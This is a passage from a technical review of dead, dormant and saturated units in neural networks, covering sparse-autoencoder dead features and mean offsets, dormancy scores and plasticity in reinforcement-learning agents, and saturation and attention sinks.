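The bias b learns slowly because changing it has the same effect whatever the input, while the effect of changing an encoder weight grows with the size of the input. When the mean is large, the active features therefore learn to reproduce it long before b does, leaving little error to move b. When all the features were frozen, b reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but when they were learning too, it had reached only 87% after a million.

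Reviving some features also kills others. As the most active features shrink, some borderline ones become always negative. These new deaths offset about half of the revivals at γ = 20 and nearly all of them at γ = 30. The number of dead features can therefore stay flat while many features die and revive.

Whether dead features recover also depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have an offset of about 15 and start with 98% of features dead, but AlphaFold3's mean is about 160 times as large. After equal training, the dead share fell to 83% on ESM3 and didn't fall at all on AlphaFold3.

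### Subtracting the mean

Researchers can set the bias b to the mean before training starts instead of waiting for the bias to learn it. On layer 24 of ESM3, ordinary training ended with about 75% of features dead. An auxiliary loss designed to revive features reduced this to about 25%. Setting b in advance kept the share close to zero throughout training.

The revived features are also useful. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts each autoencoder captured on this layer, counting a concept if at least one feature identified it reliably. An ordinary autoencoder with 8,192 features captured 73. A centered one captured 127, and a centered one with only 2,048 features captured 100. The network therefore represented concepts that the ordinary autoencoder missed.

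The average can be the wrong center, though, because in four of the 19 models a few tokens with extreme activations pull it away from where most tokens lie. On layer 16 of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of features started out dead without centering, and 89% did after subtracting the average. Subtracting the geometric median instead, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced the share to zero.

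### Activations confined to a few directions

Centering did not solve the problem in Evo1, a DNA model that was one of the main models in the study. It lowered the initial death rate from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of features were still dead after training. In this model, four of the 4,096 principal components (directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them) carry 99% of the variance. Features that happen to line up with those four directions have scores that vary widely, so they take the top places on every input. The other features have positive scores on some inputs but are always outranked. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removed all the initial death. But it also trains the autoencoder to reproduce directions with hardly any variance as accurately as the main ones, which researchers may not want.

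Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, had already connected dead features to a milder form of this concentration. They measured it with the effective rank. If pₖ is the spread of the activations along direction k divided by the total spread over all directions, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

The effective rank is 100 if the activations vary equally in 100 directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. In several families of language models, it was about 60% of the width for the outputs of attention blocks and about 90% for the residual stream and the outputs of feed-forward blocks. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it took 39% of the directions in the attention output to recover over 99% of the performance lost by removing that output. For the feed-forward output, it took 95%. The attention heads overlap in the directions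 they write to, and the matrix that combines their outputs shrinks some directions further.

Wang and colleagues then examined a published set of autoencoders for the same model. Dead features were most common in the attention outputs of every layer and in the last two feed-forward outputs, where the effective rank was low. They then initialized each feature within the directions where the activations vary most. Together with a modified optimizer, this cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of a million features.

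Geometry may not explain all of that drop. The modified optimizer, SparseAdam, updates a feature's momentum only when the feature has a gradient. With the usual optimizer, a feature that activates after a long inactive period can receive an oversized update from outdated momentum and become inactive again, which is a training problem. Simon and colleagues found that centering alone left many features dead only when the effective rank was below about 2% of the width. They calculate effective rank from variances, which gives lower numbers, but attention outputs still seem to be far above that threshold. The concentration in attention outputs probably puts many features at a disadvantage during training without killing them at the start.

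### Methods that treat death as a training problem

In most earlier work, researchers tried to revive dead features without asking why they had died. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced resampling, which periodically gives dead features new weights aimed at inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly. A later method, ghost gradients, gives dead features an artificial gradient.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) developed this idea into an auxiliary loss. A feature counts as dead once it hasn't fired for about 10 million tokens. The autoencoder's ordinary error on an input is e = x − x̂, and the 512 dead features with the highest scores produce their own reconstruction of that error, ê. Training then minimizes

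reconstruction error + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32, which gives these features a gradient at about 10% extra cost.

This can work very well. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a similar loss and reports at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. Results were more mixed for autoencoders trained on a weather model. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that those with a smaller k took much longer to revive their dead features, and that some never revived them all. That fits the top-k formula, in which a smaller k raises the value a feature needs to activate.

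Simon and colleagues explain that the auxiliary loss fails when the offset is large because it uses only positive scores, so features whose scores are always negative still get no gradient from it. The loss mainly helps by keeping other features' scores from falling below zero while the threshold drops. This prevented most of the new deaths at γ = 20 but almost none at γ = 30.

Resampling can also destabilize training. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose features have learned thresholds. In one layer of the language model SmolLM3-3B, every run that resampled dead features without resetting their thresholds became unstable at some point, while none of the runs with resets collapsed.

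### Feature starvation

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* instead attributes inactive features to overlap between the features themselves. Many autoencoders keep most features at zero with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations. When the features' directions overlap strongly, a small change in the input can change which set of features describes it with the smallest penalty. An encoder with a single layer can't reproduce such abrupt switches, and some features end up with scores stuck below zero. The paper proposes adapting the L1 penalty to each feature and adding a second penalty on squared activations. In its comparison of the new autoencoder with a top-k autoencoder, neither used an auxiliary loss.

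| Data | Features active per input (approx.) | Dead, top-k | Dead, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, strong overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

The new autoencoder had fewer dead features than the top-k autoencoder, but on Llama with about 32 active features, its reconstructions explained only 20% of the variance in the activations, compared with 51% for the top-k autoencoder. The paper attributes some of the remaining dead features to limited data, since about 400 million tokens may not contain enough rare patterns for all 131,072 features to respond to.

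The artificial test may also involve an offset. Its overlapping directions all share a component v, which makes up √0.9 ≈ 0.95 of each. If 16 of them are active with strength 1, every input contains about 15.2 times v, while the parts that differ add up to a length of only about 1.3. The offset is then about 12. For k = 16 and a dictionary of 1,024, Simon and colleagues' formula predicts that 96% of features start out dead, close to the 97.7% in the table. If the strengths varied between inputs, the offset would be smaller. The paper reports how much the directions overlap but not the offset, so its results don't show which of the two explains the dead features. Retraining both autoencoders on centered activations would probably show this.

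### Dead features that still fire

An offset probably can't explain the dead features in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The paper uses artificial activations that combine 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations and hierarchies. The offset, a constant vector added to each activation, has a length of only 0.5, while the activations have an average length of 28.

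Dead features still appeared, mostly when only about 15 features could fire per input. They were most common in Matryoshka autoencoders, in which nested subsets of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input on their own. An auxiliary loss tailored to this design reduced the number of dead features but didn't eliminate them. Other designs had none, including an ordinary L1 autoencoder whose penalty increased gradually at the start of training.

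These features did fire occasionally, but too rarely to be detected in the window used to identify dead features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this to mean that training had settled into a poor solution. A rarely firing feature hasn't necessarily learned a rare concept, so a researcher who finds one should also check which inputs activate it.

Features that are active at the start can also die during training. Simon and colleagues trained a centered autoencoder on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. No features were dead at the start, but about 80% died during training at the strongest L1 penalty they tried. A very high learning rate can have the same effect. Features that die during training therefore need different remedies from those that are dead at the start.

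### Features that are almost always on

Some dictionary features have the opposite problem and fire on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and other researchers have treated them as a fault. For example, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith tried to remove them by adding a penalty during training.

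Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are an artifact of training. They removed the subspace spanned by an autoencoder's dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new one learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again, so the cause lies in the activations.

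This test alone doesn't show that the features carry information, because removing their directions also removes any constant offset along them. A feature closely aligned with a large offset would fire on every input and carry no information. However, most of the densest features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, and both members fire often. An offset would keep one member always on and the other always off. The pairs are better explained by a quantity that takes both positive and negative values, since a feature's activation can't be negative and the autoencoder needs one feature for each sign.

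Some dense features have a recognizable role. A few track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, information a model can use at every token. In layer 25, about 20% of the dense features raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others affect how confident the model is. Removing one pair of these features changed the spread of the model's predictions. The change was much smaller when the researchers held the scale of the final normalization fixed, so the pair seems to work mainly through that scale.

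The meaning of some dense pairs seems to depend on the text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model towards one member of a pair, the continuation often moved to the topic that member matched in that passage. An automated judge rated the match unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when given examples from elsewhere.

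Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones, so their title claims somewhat more than they show. Given their evidence, though, removing every dense feature during training would probably discard real information.

### Dead features and missing concepts

A high death rate is weak evidence that a network represents few concepts. In SynthSAEBench, the data contain four times as many directions as the dictionary has features, so a shortage of things to represent can't explain the dead features. On ESM3, centering the activations revealed dozens of concepts that the ordinary autoencoder had missed in the same network. A low death rate isn't evidence of many concepts either, because an auxiliary loss can keep features active without making them meaningful, and autoencoders can learn active features even from networks with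 random weights.

A high death rate usually indicates that the activations have a mean that is large compared with the variation around it, or that their variation is confined to a few directions. Both are properties of the network, but a count of dead features is a poor way to measure them because it also depends on k, the learning rate and the length of training. Simon and colleagues' two measures, the offset and the effective rank, require only a batch of activations, not an autoencoder. If both measures look unremarkable and many features are still dead, the training settings are the more likely cause.

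## Do dormant neurons show that a network has lost its ability to learn?

Researchers also count inactive units in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They often treat a growing count as a sign that the agent's network is losing plasticity, its ability to learn something new. But the count doesn't always match the result of a more direct test, in which researchers train the network on a new task and compare its progress with that of a freshly initialized network.

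### The dormancy score

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a widely used measure of inactivity. For each unit, they average the absolute activation over a batch of inputs, then divide by the average for the whole layer:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ|)

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i, E is the average over the inputs and H is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold τ.

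Suppose a layer has four units with average activations of 6, 1.7, 0.3 and 0. The layer's average is 2, so the scores are 3, 0.85, 0.15 and 0. With τ = 0.1, only the last unit is dormant. If the first unit's average later rises to 12, the layer's average becomes 3.5 and the third unit's score falls to 0.09. The third unit now counts as dormant too, although its own output hasn't changed.

A threshold above zero can also label a useful unit dormant. A unit that outputs 10 on one game screen in a hundred and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, so it would score about 0.05 in the original layer. With τ = 0, a ReLU unit is dormant only if it outputs 0 on every input in the batch. But Sokar and colleagues used batches of 64 inputs, and a unit that fires on one input in a hundred has a 53% chance of outputting 0 on all 64. The share of dormant units hardly changed when they tried batches of 32 to 1,024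 inputs, though that test used τ = 0.1, which would count many rarely firing units as dormant anyway.

### Why dormant units accumulate in agents

Sokar and colleagues mainly studied DQN, an agent that plays Atari video games by estimating how many future points each action will lead to. The training target for each estimate is the reward DQN has just received plus its own estimate for the next screen, so the targets change whenever the estimates do. The share of units with a score of zero rose steadily during training.

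To test whether the changing targets were responsible, the researchers trained an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over 100 passes through the data. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes, the number rose, jumping at each shuffle. An agent's inputs also change, because it reaches different screens as its play improves. To remove this change, the researchers trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games. Dormancy still grew, but it fell when the agents fit fixed random targets instead. In these experiments, changing targets were the main cause, and changing inputs seem to have mattered little.

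Most units that became dormant stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not lower the agents' scores. Removing a silent unit can't change the output at that moment, but the scores show that these units would not have become useful later. They don't show that dormancy was harmless, because the agents that kept the dormant units couldn't use them either.

Increasing the number of training updates an agent makes per step of play also led to more dormant units and lower scores. In another experiment, a previously trained network with many dormant units and a new network with random weights were both trained to imitate a skilled agent. The new network kept improving, while the old one got worse. This is good evidence that the old network had lost plasticity, but not that dormancy caused the loss, since long training had changed much else in the network.

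### Resetting dormant units

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention that Sokar and colleagues call ReDo. Usually every 1,000 steps, it gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If the unit was completely silent, the reset doesn't change the network's output, but the unit can start learning again.

On 17 Atari games, DQN's scores collapsed when it made four or eight times the usual number of updates per step. ReDo prevented this, and the agents benefited from the extra updates. With four times as many updates, DQN with ReDo nearly matched the ordinary agent's score with a quarter as much play. ReDo also did better than shrinking all the weights slightly during training or periodically resetting a whole layer. As a control, the researchers reset the same number of randomly chosen units, or of the most active ones, and learning collapsed,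 so the benefit did not come from fresh weights alone.

Dormant units also accumulated in SAC, another type of agent, on simulated walking and running tasks, but ReDo brought no gain. Sokar and colleagues suggest that the usual networks are larger than these tasks require. When the networks were half as wide, ReDo raised the average return on one task from 3,964 to 4,472, but the results varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. A growing number of dormant units can therefore limit learning in one agent without visibly affecting it in another.

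### Dead units and measured plasticity

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, measured plasticity directly. They regularly paused an agent's training, copied its network, and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on random targets it had never seen. If ℓ is the error on such targets, θ the network's weights at the pause and θ* the weights after those steps, then

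plasticity = b − E[ℓ(θ*)]

where b is a fixed baseline error and E is the average over several sets of random targets. Plasticity is lost if this value falls during the agent's training.

Lyle and colleagues trained 128 DQN agents on simple tasks that involve choosing an action in response to an image. They compared the agents' plasticity, or ability to learn, with four statistics, including the share of inactive units and the size of the weights. For each statistic, they found one task where it rose with plasticity and another where it fell as plasticity rose, and the correlations were weak. Plasticity also often declined in networks without saturated units. The researchers conclude that none of these statistics causes plasticity loss. Inactive units therefore can't explain the loss in general, but they could still cause it in some networks.

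The same paper describes a case in which dead units clearly are the problem. A small network memorized random labels for images of digits, and the researchers then replaced the labels with new ones. The optimizer, Adam, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The first average adapts faster than the second, so a sudden increase in the gradient produces oversized steps. With Adam's usual settings, if the gradient jumps from almost zero to a constant value, the first step is about three times the normal size and the tenth about six times. These steps killed most of the network's ReLU units, and changing Adam's settings prevented this.

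Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, 2023) found a counterexample in networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative totals by a small number instead of setting them to zero. When trained on 1,280 images of digits with periodically shuffled labels, these networks lost plasticity, as ReLU networks did. Their error eventually exceeded that of a network without activation functions, which can compute only linear functions. Neither the share of dormant units nor the size of the weight updates consistently predicted which networks would lose plasticity.

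A unit can also become less useful by being active all the time. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a ReLU unit whose weighted sum of inputs is always positive passes that sum on unchanged. The unit still gets gradients and has a healthy dormancy score, but it no longer adds a bend to the function the network computes. With too many of these "zombie units", the network can represent fewer functions. The paper identifies several such mechanisms that work independently, so preventing one may not preserve plasticity. Combining layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values on each input, with a penalty on large weights worked well across many tasks.

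### Scoring units by their gradients

In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the dormancy score misclassifies units in many modern networks. First, some networks add the outputs of several branches before the activation function. If one branch contributes 3 and another −3, the sum is 0 even though both are working. Second, a leaky ReLU unit can have an output close to zero while its weights still get a gradient. Third, normalization layers rescale the values, so a unit's recorded activation partly depends on the other units in its layer.

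Their alternative, GraMa, has the same form as the dormancy score but uses gradients:

Gᵢ = E‖gᵢ‖ / ((1/H) Σₖ E‖gₖ‖)

Here gᵢ is the gradient that reaches unit i. The paper's formula uses the gradient with respect to the unit's output, but the paper's proof that GraMa agrees with the dormancy score on dead ReLU units uses the gradient with respect to the unit's weights. The difference matters because a dead ReLU unit can have a large gradient at its output and zero gradient at its weights.

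For example, suppose the gradients at the weights of the four units above average 0.01, 2, 5.99 and 0. The table compares the two scores, taking the first unit's average activation as 12:

| Unit | Dormancy score | GraMa score | Reset by dormancy (τ = 0.1)? | Reset by GraMa (τ = 0.01)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 | 0.005 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.0 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.09 | 3.0 | Yes | No |
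| 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The first unit is very active but has almost stopped learning, perhaps because its outgoing weights are close to zero. The third unit is barely active but changing faster than any other.

Liu and colleagues sorted the units of a real agent into the same four groups. The agent used BRO-net, a branched network with layer normalization, and had to make a simulated dog walk. ReDo missed many units with small gradients and reset many with large ones, including some that were also highly active. But this comparison measures a unit's ability to learn by the size of its gradient, as GraMa does, so ReDo is wrong by definition wherever the two methods disagree.

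The agents' performance is a more independent test. The next table shows average returns on four tasks relative to the same agent without resets, over three runs:

| Task | Resets by GraMa | Resets by dormancy (ReDo) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, standing | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Humanoid, running | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Dog, standing | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Dog, walking | 1.08 | 0.94 |

In a plain ReLU network, resetting units by GraMa and by ReDo worked about equally well, as Liu and colleagues expected. With tanh units, whose output flattens at both ends, GraMa performed better than ReDo, but the share of units with tiny gradients kept rising despite the resets. Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

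### What a gradient score misses

A small gradient can also mean that a unit has finished learning. If a unit handles one part of a task and the network no longer makes errors on that part, the unit receives almost no gradient, and resetting it would erase what it has learned. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about whole networks, comparing many versions of an activation function on a sequence of tasks. Final accuracy had a correlation of −0.51 with the share of dead units, but only −0.11 with gradient size. Versions with fewer than about 8% dead units reached 27% to 33% accuracy, and those with more than 25% reached at most 20%. The share of dead units was the better warning sign in that setting, though it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

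GraMa can't detect zombie units either, because they receive gradients. It also scores each unit relative to its own layer, so a thousandfold drop in every gradient would leave all the scores unchanged. GraMa takes the least computation when it reuses the batch gradient from training, but in that gradient a large positive contribution from one input can cancel a large negative one from another.

In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) therefore reset only units that have both low activations and small gradients. They simulated three drones that provide emergency communications and share one network. In the network's first policy layer, about 45% of units were dormant but only 17% had small gradients. Part of this gap comes from the thresholds. A unit counted as dormant if its activation was below half the layer's average, but its gradient counted as small only if it was below 8% of the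 layer's average gradient. The classification of 5% to 18% of the units in the policy layers also changed depending on which drone's observations the researchers used.

### Dead units and the background of a video game

Dormancy counts have also been used to measure how complex a task is. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose first three layers, the encoder, kept their random starting weights while the later layers learned. Of the 64 ReLU units in the first trained layer, 1 to 11 were active in Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders. Silencing the active units reduced the agents to random play. Norton concluded that the number of active units tracks a game's complexity, since Pong involves little more than a ball and two paddles.

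Later that year, Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, withdrew that conclusion, because the games also differ in their offset, the ratio that predicts dead features in sparse autoencoders:

| Game | Pixel values that change | Median offset after the encoder | Live units of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6.3% | 27.5 | 1 to 11 |
| Breakout | 16.5% | 2.9 | 15 to 21 |
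| Space Invaders | 31.5% | 1.3 | 35 to 44 |

Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the average screen is large compared with the differences between screens. A random filter treats the constant and changing parts alike, so this offset is roughly the same in the encoder's output. Norton also derived a formula that estimates the offset from a sample of inputs and the layer sizes. In all 44 conditions tested, the estimate was within 25% of the median offset measured across random encoders.

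To test whether the offset was responsible, Norton subtracted the average Pong screen from every screen and changed nothing else. The offset fell from between 23 and 33 to about 0.7, and the number of live units rose from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63. A unit counted as live here if its total was positive on at least 1% of screens. Norton also ran a test that left the screens unchanged and added a fixed list of numbers to the encoder's output. Lowering the offset this way left 56 to 63 units live, and raising it left only 2 or 3. Because the same game can end with almost all or almost none of its units live, the order of the counts across games is not evidence about how complex the games are.

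The agents also learned much faster after the subtraction. All of them reached a score of 18 (Pong's maximum is 21) within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with a trained encoder on unaltered screens. Without the subtraction, none of them reached 18 within 50 million steps. The original encoder's outputs still contained the information needed to play. A weighted sum of them gave the positions of the ball and paddles fairly accurately, with an R² of at least 0.83 (1 would be exact).

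The task has some effect on how many units stay alive, but the effect isn't consistent. In image classifiers with one kind of output layer, harder tasks left fewer units alive. With another kind, raising the number of classes from 2 to 32 increased the median number of live units from 10 to 50, which fits Norton's earlier view.

### How large training steps kill units

In sparse autoencoders trained on AlphaFold3 and similar models, most dead features were dead before training began. Norton shows that a large mean offset in the inputs can also kill features during training. In autoencoders trained on GPT-2, almost no features were dead at the end of training when the offset was removed, but 99% were dead when it was eight times its normal value. Most of those had been alive at the start, and most had died by step 50. Norton kept the overall size of the inputs fixed, so larger inputs can't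 explain the result.

Norton's explanation also involves the size of the training steps. In one step, Adam normally moves a weight no further than roughly the learning rate. But a unit has many weights, and when their changes all raise or all lower its total, the effects add up:

largest change in the total ≈ learning rate × number of inputs × typical input size

The first trained layer of the Atari agents has 3,136 inputs per unit, and the next has 64. With the agents' learning rate of 0.00025 and inputs of size 1, one step can move a unit's total by about 0.78 in the first layer but only 0.016 in the second. If the inputs also have a large offset, such a step moves the total by a similar amount on every screen and can push it below zero on all of them.

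In the Breakout agents, the first layer lost 75% of its units and the second lost 27%. Another theory, in which negative weights build up after ReLU layers, also predicts that the first layer loses more. In image classifiers, Norton found that as the number of inputs grew, the learning rate had to fall roughly in proportion to keep the same number of units alive, as the account predicts. In sparse autoencoders, the first test of this relationship failed, but a version that Norton corrected afterwards agreed with it. The evidence for the step size is therefore weaker than the evidence for the offset.

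### Expert play with few live units

In Norton's earlier study, five Pong agents with only 3 to 8 live units finished with scores of 16 to 20. Three Breakout agents with 20 to 23 live units scored 221 to 351, compared with 388 for an agent with a trained encoder. These networks could still learn, but slowly. The Pong agents needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with a trained encoder to reach an average score of zero.

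More live units didn't always help either. When Norton divided the first trained layer's learning rate by 49, 36 to 46 units stayed alive in Breakout instead of 9 to 26, but the agents scored lower. The smaller learning rate may itself have slowed the agents' learning, so this doesn't prove that the extra units were useless. Subtracting the average screen in Breakout raised the number of live units to 30 to 37. The agents reached their first score of 10 three to five times sooner, but their average score over the whole run did not clearly improve and stayed about 200 points below agents with a trained encoder. In an image classifier, a higher offset reduced the live units from 58 to 19 of 64, while accuracy rose slightly.

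Other results do link more live units to better performance. Among 420 small networks trained on images of digits, the number of live units predicted error better than layer width did. In Pong, agents with more live units learned faster, but they also had a smaller offset, which could have sped up learning by itself.

Agents with a trained encoder also show that a low count of live units can be temporary. In Pong, the count fell to between 16 and 23 within the first half million steps, then recovered to 63 or 64. Over the same period, the encoder learned to produce outputs with a much smaller offset. Norton did not test whether the smaller offset revived the units, but that would fit how later layers in other networks recover when their inputs change. So Sokar and colleagues' finding that dormant units stay dormant doesn't hold for every agent.

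All of Norton's networks are small, and the agents played only three games, mostly with one run for each encoder and setting. Repeated Breakout runs with the same encoder differed by up to 7 live units. The jump from about 5 live units to about 60 is too large to be chance variation, but the smaller differences in Breakout are less certain. In the agents, changing the offset also changed the size of the inputs, so either could have affected the number of live units. Norton also didn't silence the 59 to 63 live units in the Pong experiment to check whether they were the ones the agents used.

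### What a count of dormant units can show

Lyle and colleagues' test with new targets directly measures whether a network as a whole can still learn, whereas a count of dormant units describes only individual units. If the network does worse on the test than a newly initialized one, a researcher can reset only the dormant units and run the test again, with a reset of randomly chosen units as a control. If only resetting the dormant units helps, they were probably part of the problem. If neither reset helps, the researcher can next check for zombie units or examine the shape of the loss.

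A count of dead units is weak evidence about the task unless the networks also match in offset, learning rate and number of inputs per unit. Even then, the output layer can reverse the effect. A low count in a layer that follows a frozen encoder is a good reason to measure the offset, which takes one pass over a sample of inputs. The count can't replace that measurement, because large training steps and changing targets also kill units. Norton recommends reporting the offset, the counting rule, the inputs and the point in training with any count of dead units.

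## What does it mean when an activation is stuck at an extreme value?

A silent ReLU unit is stuck at zero, the only limit a ReLU has. Sigmoid and tanh functions have a limit at each end, and an attention weight can't go below 0 or above 1. Close to these limits the function is saturated, so a recording can show the same extreme value repeatedly. A saturated unit may have stopped learning, but it may also be producing a yes-or-no output or supplying a constant that the rest of the network depends on.

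### Measuring saturation

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1, with slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Tanh rises from −1 to 1, with slope 1 − tanh²(z). In a softmax, a token's attention weight p has slope p(1 − p) with respect to its own score. With two tokens, p is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores.

| Function | Steepest slope | Slope at z = 5 | Slope at z = −5 | Slope is below 0.001 when z is |
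|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | beyond ±6.9 |
| Tanh | 1 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | beyond ±4.1 |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| Softmax, two tokens (z = score difference) | 0.25 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | beyond ±6.9 |

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* counts a unit as saturated when its slope is below 0.001. In one experiment, the researchers multiplied the input to every activation function by a factor between 0.25 and 2 for one pass through the data, then removed the factor. With sigmoid or tanh units, the fraction of saturated units failed to recover in about half the cases, compared with 13% for leaky ReLU and its variants. But accuracy on the current task returned to 95% of its earlier level in almost 99% of all cases, and after the strongest rescaling the sigmoid and tanh networks regained it fastest. Lasting saturation is therefore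 weak evidence that a network no longer works on its current task.

The same slope threshold can give different results for equivalent units. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, a researcher can rewrite any tanh unit as a sigmoid unit that computes the same thing. At z = 3.8, the tanh has a slope of 0.002, while the sigmoid in the rewritten version receives 7.6 and has a slope of 0.0005, so only the rewritten version counts as saturated. A leaky ReLU unit with a typical leak never counts as saturated, because its slope never falls below the threshold.

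The paper therefore uses a different criterion for each kind of function when it compares dead units. It looks for outputs close to 1 or −1 with tanh, outputs close to zero with ReLU, and outputs that are small compared with the rest of the batch with Swish or leaky ReLU. A single rule based on output size would reverse the classification for tanh, because tanh is steepest at an output of 0, while a unit stuck at 1 would get a healthy dormancy score.

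### Switching and pinned units

Here are the outputs of two tanh units on the same eight inputs, rounded to two decimals:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Unit B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both units have a saturation fraction of 100% and an average absolute activation of 1.00. But unit A switches between its limits, so it sorts the inputs into two groups, which the next layer can use. Unit B stays at one limit and acts as a constant. A researcher can tell them apart by counting separately how often each unit is near its upper and its lower limit. Gradient attribution can miss the inputs that determine which way unit A switches, because the activation function's slope is close to zero at both limits.

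Another test is to replace each unit's output with its average. This changes nothing for unit B, but it sets unit A to 0 on every input and removes the decision. Setting the output to zero is a poor substitute, because later units can depend on a constant output. If a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(3B − 2), zeroing B lowers that unit's output from 1 to 0, even though B carries no information about the input.

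As with silent units, the label "pinned" describes a unit's behavior only on the inputs tested. Eight inputs are too few to show that unit B never switches.

### Gates and hard attention

Saturation turned out to be useful structure in LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which were common in language processing before transformers. An LSTM reads text one step at a time and updates a memory cell c:

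c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

Here g_t is new content, and the forget gate f_t and input gate i_t are sigmoid units. A forget gate pinned close to 1 lets the cell retain its value over many steps. After 100 steps, a gate of 0.99 keeps 37% of the value, while a gate of 0.9 keeps only 0.003%.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) counted how often each gate was below 0.1 and how often it was above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 most of the time, and none was always below 0.1, so no cell discarded its previous value at every step. Some cells tracked recognizable features of the text, such as whether it was inside quotation marks.

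In transformers, growing weights can push attention towards hard selection, where a head averages the tokens with the highest score and gives the others almost no weight. The head computes each score from a query vector for the current token and a key vector for the token it might attend to. If the weights that produce both vectors double, every score quadruples. With scores of 2, 2 and 1, the attention weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. After one doubling they are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and after another the third token's weight is practically zero.

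*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2021) reports that the weights of the language model T5 grew during training. Merrill and colleagues proved that such growth brings a transformer closer to a version with fully saturated attention. In this version, some heads selected a few positions and others averaged over the whole text, so saturated heads can do precise work, such as helping a network count.

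### Attention sinks

Many heads in language models put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues (2023) called this pattern an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, so the pattern hardly depends on what the text means.

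Sinks probably exist because softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head can't ignore every token. Its output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors:

output = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ

The first token usually has a very short value vector. Suppose the vector has length 0.1 and the token receives an attention weight of 0.95, while the remaining 0.05 goes to tokens with value vectors of length 2. The output is then at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 ≈ 0.2 long, a tenth of what the head could add by attending only to one of the other tokens.

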